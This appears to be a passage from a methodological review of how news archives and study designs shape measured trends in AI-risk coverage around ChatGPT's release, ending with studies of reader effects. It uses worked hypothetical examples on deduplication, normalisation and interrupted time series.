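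An archive's search results for past years can also change. *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases* reports a 2019 test in which researchers ran identical searches in Factiva and Nexis Uni roughly every week from February to October. In late summer, Factiva's results for the Associated Press grew by nearly 50% because it had begun to include the agency's photo service. The increase affected only stories from 2015 onwards. A researcher who charted the agency's AI coverage that autumn might therefore have found a jump in 2015 caused by Factiva's change and wrongly attributed it to the warnings Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had given shortly before.

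Nexis Uni had smaller fluctuations that the researchers could not explain. The total for one search varied by 7,606 stories, or 8% of its maximum of about 92,000. A search of BBC material returned over four million stories, and its total varied by less than 2%. Errors of this size can't account for a surge like the one in 2023, but they could easily produce a modest rise or fall from one year to the next.

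Media Cloud's overall size has changed much more. Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Media Cloud 2.0*, link rapid growth in the archive to large additions of sources, including those in 2013 and 2017. Volume has declined since 2022, and they aren't sure why. Websites may be blocking automated visitors because of generative AI, or fewer sites may be offering the feeds that Media Cloud uses to find new stories. Because the decline coincided with a boom in AI news, raw counts from the archive may understate that boom. Media Cloud also replaced its old system in December 2023 and finished reprocessing older stories only in September 2025, so repeating the Tow Center's 2023 search for ChatGPT stories may give somewhat different numbers.

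GDELT and Common Crawl News, two free news collections, are about the same size but draw on mostly different websites. El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, found 96 million articles in GDELT and 104 million in Common Crawl News for the first half of 2023, but only 5.4% of all the websites appeared in both. They also write that 46% of GDELT comes from websites with ten or fewer articles. This must mean 46% of websites, not articles, because ten articles from each of GDELT's 63,325 websites would make up less than 1% of its total. The number of outlets in a database is therefore a poor guide to where its articles come from.

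GDELT also has duplicates and gaps. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026), a study of news about large American companies, relied on Media Cloud alone because GDELT's headlines were often cut off and heavily duplicated. In June 2025, GDELT's main database of article labels stopped recording for more than 17 days. A monthly chart based on it would show coverage of every topic, including AI, falling by about half that month. Klimin rebuilt part of the missing period from web archives but recovered only about 14% of the expected number of articles. The recovered articles also differ in tone and subject from GDELT's usual ones, so they can't simply fill the gap.

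Different archives can still agree on broad patterns. *Two Tales of the World* (2016) compared two global news databases, GDELT and Event Registry. The databases had starkly different numbers of articles and sources but gave a very similar picture of which parts of the world were in the news. A trend that appears in two archives with different sources is therefore much more convincing than one that appears in a single archive, however large.

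Google Search is convenient for free websites, but it was not built to count old news. Ryazanov and colleagues ran all their searches from the United States and warn that results vary slightly by region. They also mention signs that Google favors recent pages, though they couldn't tell whether this affected their sample. If Google had found relevant pages from before ChatGPT at half the rate it found later ones, the real increase would have been about 3.2-fold instead of 6.4-fold. Their searches returned an average of 288 results each, and if Google cut off any of the longer lists, the busiest sites would be missing articles too. Coverage certainly rose steeply, because counts from other archives show the same thing, but the size of the increase is less certain.

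### When are two articles the same?

Exact copies are easy to remove, but newspapers often shorten an agency story or give it a new headline. To find these altered copies, a program can compare the word sequences in two articles. Suppose each article has 400 different five-word sequences and they share 360. Together they contain 440 different sequences, so the overlap is 360 ÷ 440, or about 82%. A team would count them as one article if its threshold for duplicates were 80%, but as two if it were 90%.

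Whether researchers keep or remove copied articles can change a trend, because copying tends to increase when a story is big. In a hypothetical corpus, 10 of 100 articles from 2022 are copies, compared with 400 of 1,000 from 2023. The total rises tenfold with the copies and less than sevenfold without them.

The choice of which copy to keep also affects comparisons between outlets. If a program keeps MSN's copy of a Guardian article and deletes the original, The Guardian will appear to cover AI less than it does. Researchers who compare outlets should keep the original where they can identify it, or record every outlet that published the story.

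### An archive that doubles its outlets

Suppose an archive holds 100 newspapers that each publish 10,000 articles a year, including 10 about AI catastrophe. The next year it adds 100 outlets. These could be newspapers just like the first 100, or technology sites that each publish 2,000 articles a year, including 20 about AI catastrophe. In both cases, no outlet changes its coverage between the two years.

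| | Year 1 | Year 2 with more newspapers | Year 2 with technology sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| All articles | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Articles about AI catastrophe | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of all articles | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Catastrophe articles in the original 100 outlets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When an archive adds outlets, the number of articles about catastrophe can double or triple even if no outlet writes more about it. Dividing by the total number of articles (normalisation) removes this false rise if the new outlets resemble the old ones. It doesn't work if the new outlets are technology sites, because they write about the subject far more often. Only a count from a fixed set of outlets is accurate in both cases.

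Normalisation still helps, especially when an archive loses articles of every kind. If GDELT is missing half of a month, the number of AI articles and the total both fall by about half, so the share stays roughly the same. Media Cloud makes this easy by showing the percentage of all stories that match a search next to the raw count. Google Search gives no reliable total to divide by.

Changes in an archive's coverage can distort the trend even when a study uses a fixed list of outlets. Ryazanov and colleagues used the same 18 sites throughout, yet only about 1% of their Fox News articles came from the six months before ChatGPT. They conclude that some sites began to cover AI seriously only after the release. That may be right, but Google might also have returned fewer of Fox's older pages. A site that large would surely have covered some of the AI news of mid-2022, such as a Google engineer's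 claim that a chatbot was sentient. MSN's share was also low, at 3.5%, possibly because the site had removed older stories from its partners. Researchers could test for missing pages by searching the same sites for a subject with steady coverage, such as dentistry, and checking whether its older articles are missing too.

Researchers can check a sample by hand to estimate how much the archive and the search terms miss. To test the archive, they can take a newspaper's complete output for several random days, list every article about AI, and count how many the archive holds. To test the search terms, they can read a large sample of the archive's AI articles and measure the precision and recall of their search for articles about catastrophe. A random sample of all articles would contain too few of these to be useful. If one article in a thousand is about AI catastrophe, reading 1,000 would turn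 up about one.

The proportion of relevant articles that a study finds is roughly the archive's coverage multiplied by the recall of the search. If an archive holds 80% of the relevant articles from 2014 and the search catches 60% of those, the study finds 48%. If those figures rise to 95% and 80% by 2023, it finds 76%. The number of articles it finds would then grow by 58% even if newspapers had published the same number of relevant articles in both years.

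## Can the datasets show what caused the change or how it affected readers?

AI news changed after ChatGPT's release, but the published datasets can't show how much of the change ChatGPT caused. Other major AI stories followed within months, some trends may have begun earlier, and most researchers compared only two periods. There is even less evidence about how the coverage affected readers. The most relevant study, from the Netherlands, found that news helped people learn that ChatGPT existed, but found no sign that the news changed their opinion of it.

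### Why a before-and-after difference doesn't identify the cause

A difference in coverage before and after ChatGPT's release reflects everything that changed between the two periods, not only the release itself. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* links the growth in headlines up to March 2023 both to ChatGPT and to a series of product launches, including that of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021*, American chatbot coverage peaked on 7 and 8 February, around the time Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot.

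The months before ChatGPT were not a neutral baseline, because AI image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had become widely available in the summer of 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues examined sentences that describe AI in human terms and found that more than a fifth of those published before ChatGPT followed one formula, about what AI "thinks" a celebrity would look like at another age. The formula was much rarer afterwards. Some of the differences between the two periods therefore come from fading interest in AI-generated pictures.

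Ryazanov and colleagues say their method can't establish causes, but they also write that some trends, above all the growth in coverage, can "almost certainly" be attributed to ChatGPT's release. They seem right about the growth, since on most of their sites at least half of the later AI articles mention ChatGPT. The release is less clearly the cause of the increase in alarm. The share of articles with danger language was about seven percentage points higher after the release, but a steady rise of about 1.2 points a month throughout the year would produce the same difference without any change at the release.

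### How the choice of dates shapes the answer

Three studies that compare coverage before and after ChatGPT use very different periods.

| Study | Before | After | Later events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paluch | 30 days | 30 days, to 30 December 2022 | Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Six months | Six months, to 31 May 2023 | The letter, but only the first two days of the statement |
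| Bucchi and colleagues | From between 2000 and 2014, depending on the outlet, to the end of 2022 | January 2023 to 19 October 2024 | Both, and more than 16 months of later news |

The Chilean study by Bucchi and colleagues has the most uneven periods. About 1,010 of its 1,466 articles come from the last 22 months, and the other 450 or so are spread over as many as 23 years. The "before" period combines news from when AI was a specialist subject with news from the year image generators became popular. It also includes December 2022, when ChatGPT was already available. The researchers write that the launch "coincided with" the shift towards optimism, and this comparison can't support a stronger claim.

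An invented example shows how much the dates matter. Suppose newspapers publish the same number of AI articles every month, and the share that mention extinction is 2% through March 2023, 8% from April to July, after the pause letter, and 2% again from August.

| Periods compared | Before | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days on each side of the release | 2% | 2% | None |
| Six months on each side | 2% | 4% | Doubled |
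| Earlier years against January 2023 to October 2024 | 2% | 3.1% | Up by about half |

All three results are correct averages, but none measures an effect of ChatGPT, because in this example nothing changed when it came out.

A very short window can also miss a real effect. Charts in Columbia Journalism Review show that online coverage of ChatGPT took off only after Paluch's 30-day window had closed. The finding that the overall trend in tone didn't change significantly at the release is therefore weak evidence about the months when most people were reading about ChatGPT.

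### What a stronger design needs

An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after an event, so researchers can separate the event's effect from an existing trend. A simple version for weekly data is:

share in week t = a + b × t + c × after + d × weeks since the event

Here a is the starting level and b is the trend before the event. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the trend.

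Suppose the share of AI articles that mention extinction starts at 2% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a week for 52 weeks. Then an event occurs, and ten weeks later the share is 8.1%. If the old trend had continued, the share would have been 5.1%, so the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. Comparing 8.1% with the average for the 52 weeks before the event, 3.3%, would give an estimate of 4.8 points.

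For AI news, researchers would need separate terms for ChatGPT's launch, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Coverage of the letter began 17 weeks after the launch, and the statement came about nine weeks after that. Monthly data would give only about two measurements between the letter and the statement, so weekly or daily data would be much better. The data would also have to continue well past the statement, so Ryazanov and colleagues' dataset would not work in its current form.

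Even daily data can't separate the effects of every event. GPT-4 came out only two weeks before newspapers covered the letter, which called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. ChatGPT's success may also have helped bring about the letter. If so, a separate term for the letter would remove part of ChatGPT's indirect influence from the estimate of its effect. Researchers would have to decide whether to measure the launch alone or everything that followed from it.

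Researchers who use this method also have to allow for autocorrelation, the tendency of one busy week to follow another. If they treat the weeks as independent, ordinary swings in coverage can look like significant effects. Brogly and McElroy (2025) studied how people write headlines rather than how newspapers cover AI's dangers. They used an interrupted time series to test whether the style of 451 million headlines and links changed when ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot came out. Of the 175 language features they measured, 91 also shifted at control dates. They did not correct for autocorrelation, which may be one reason the method found so many breaks.

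Another approach is to use the data to find when coverage changed. *Triangulating Temporal Dynamics in Multilingual Swiss Online News* (2026) describes a method that averages coverage over three weeks, then runs several programs to detect sudden changes. It keeps a change only if at least two programs find it at about the same time. If alarm in AI news rose abruptly in late March 2023, the letter would be a more likely cause than the launch in November, though three-week averages would make the letter's effect hard to separate from that of GPT-4.

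Comparing AI with another subject would help rule out general changes in the news. Researchers could measure warnings in the same newspapers' coverage of gene editing, for example. If the share of articles with warnings rose by 7 percentage points for AI and 3 for gene editing, the best estimate of the change specific to AI would be 4 percentage points. This assumes that the two subjects would otherwise have followed similar trends.

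PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a study that used both techniques to examine visits to news websites. The researchers found no immediate fall after ChatGPT's launch, although many people had expected ChatGPT to reduce traffic. The clearest breaks came in November 2023 and August 2024, and after the second, traffic fell by about 13% relative to 100 retail sites. A simple comparison of the months before and after the launch would have missed this later fall.

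The comparison subject must be something that ChatGPT did not affect. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares academic articles by two groups of researchers before and after the release. It acknowledges that the difference is not an effect of using ChatGPT, because both groups had access to it. Comparing AI news in Chile and Britain would have the same weakness. Cryptocurrency news would also be a poor choice, because the exchange FTX collapsed in the same month ChatGPT came out.

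No published study of AI risk news seems to combine all of these elements. Paluch's study comes closest, with seven years of articles, a preregistered plan, and a test for changes in trend around the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But it has no terms for the letter or the statement, no comparison subject, and no measure of catastrophic risk.

Paluch's results also show why a comparison subject matters. The only significant change in the overall trend in tone was a decline that began with GPT-3's release on 28 May 2020. Few people outside the field noticed the release. But George Floyd had been murdered three days earlier, which may have made AI coverage more negative, and the pandemic was dominating the news. Any of these could have contributed to the decline, but in a model with a term only for GPT-3, the estimated effect of GPT-3 would include all of it.

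Most of the data needed for a better study exist. Shen built daily measures from ten years of Wall Street Journal articles, but used them to explain share prices, not to test what changed the coverage. *Infini-News* (2026) offers a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles spanning ten years, archived close to the time of publication. Researchers could use it to count stories about AI extinction risk each week in a fixed set of outlets, and share the list of article numbers so others could check the result.

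### What article counts miss about readers

An article count gives the same weight to a story at the top of the BBC's home page and one that hardly anyone opens. A hundred articles with 1,000 readers each reach fewer people than one article with five million. Most of the datasets also leave out television, radio and social media, where many people get their news.

The number of AI articles in Ryazanov and colleagues' corpus grew in the same pattern as Google searches for AI and ChatGPT. That suggests a link between coverage and public interest but doesn't show which came first. People may have searched because of the news, editors may have responded to public interest, or both may have reacted to ChatGPT itself.

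### The Amsterdam panel study

*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) combined a content analysis with repeated surveys of the same people to connect coverage with readers. The University of Amsterdam team wanted to know whether ChatGPT had set off a moral panic, a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. They collected 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed people in four rounds over the same months. The number of respondents they analysed fell from 1,212 in the first round to 750 in the last.

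In an earlier survey round, people had reported how many days a week they used each of 17 outlets, with print and online editions counted separately. For each outlet, the researchers multiplied those days by the number of articles about ChatGPT it had published in the four weeks before a survey round, then added up the products. Suppose someone reads one newspaper five days a week and another two days a week, and the first published 20 articles and the second 5. That person's exposure is 5 × 20 + 2 × 5 = 110. The researchers took the logarithm of this total so that a few heavy readers would not dominate the results.

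They also measured exposure to tone by multiplying each outlet's part of the total by its average sentiment towards ChatGPT and adding the results. If the first newspaper scored −0.1 and the second +0.2, the result would be 100 × −0.1 + 10 × 0.2 = −8. A language model rated each sentence that named ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, and its ratings matched fairly well with those of a person who coded 100 of the sentences (alpha 0.78).

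Exposure to coverage helped predict who learned about ChatGPT. Among people who had not heard of it by one round, the model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure would have heard of it by the next, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. The model adjusts for age, education, attitudes to technology and other differences. But exposure to positive or negative coverage did not predict whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse, and exposure to coverage that made ChatGPT seem powerful did not predict how large an effect they expected.

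The estimates are precise enough to make a large effect of negative coverage unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The exposure measure is also rough, because someone who reads a newspaper every day may skip all its technology articles.

Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a moral panic in the news. Coverage of ChatGPT rose and then fell, and its average tone stayed about the same. The survey averages are harder to interpret.

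| | January–February | March–April | July–August | September–October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Expected effect on society, from none (1) to large (7) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Expected effect, from worse (1) to better (7) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

The researchers report that people came to expect a smaller and slightly more positive effect on society, but both trends appear to depend on the starting point. The statistical model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so the first round can serve only as a baseline, and the trends begin in March and April. From the first round to the last, the average expected effect grew, and opinion about whether it would be good or bad barely changed.

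Opinion of ChatGPT was most negative in March and April, around the time of the pause letter. The letter may have worried people, but the group answering the question had also changed. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT were asked about it, and those who had just learned of it may have been more sceptical.

The study also can't show how readers reacted to warnings of extinction. Its search would miss an article about Geoffrey Hinton's warning if the article didn't name ChatGPT. If the article did, the sentiment score would exclude any sentence that mentioned AI but not ChatGPT. The Dutch press could therefore have published many more stories about extinction without making coverage of ChatGPT look more negative.

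### An experiment with extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of such stories directly, in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased people's fear of a catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. Because the researchers chose who saw which headlines, the experiments provide much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey can. However, they tested readers' reactions and did not examine newspapers' coverage.
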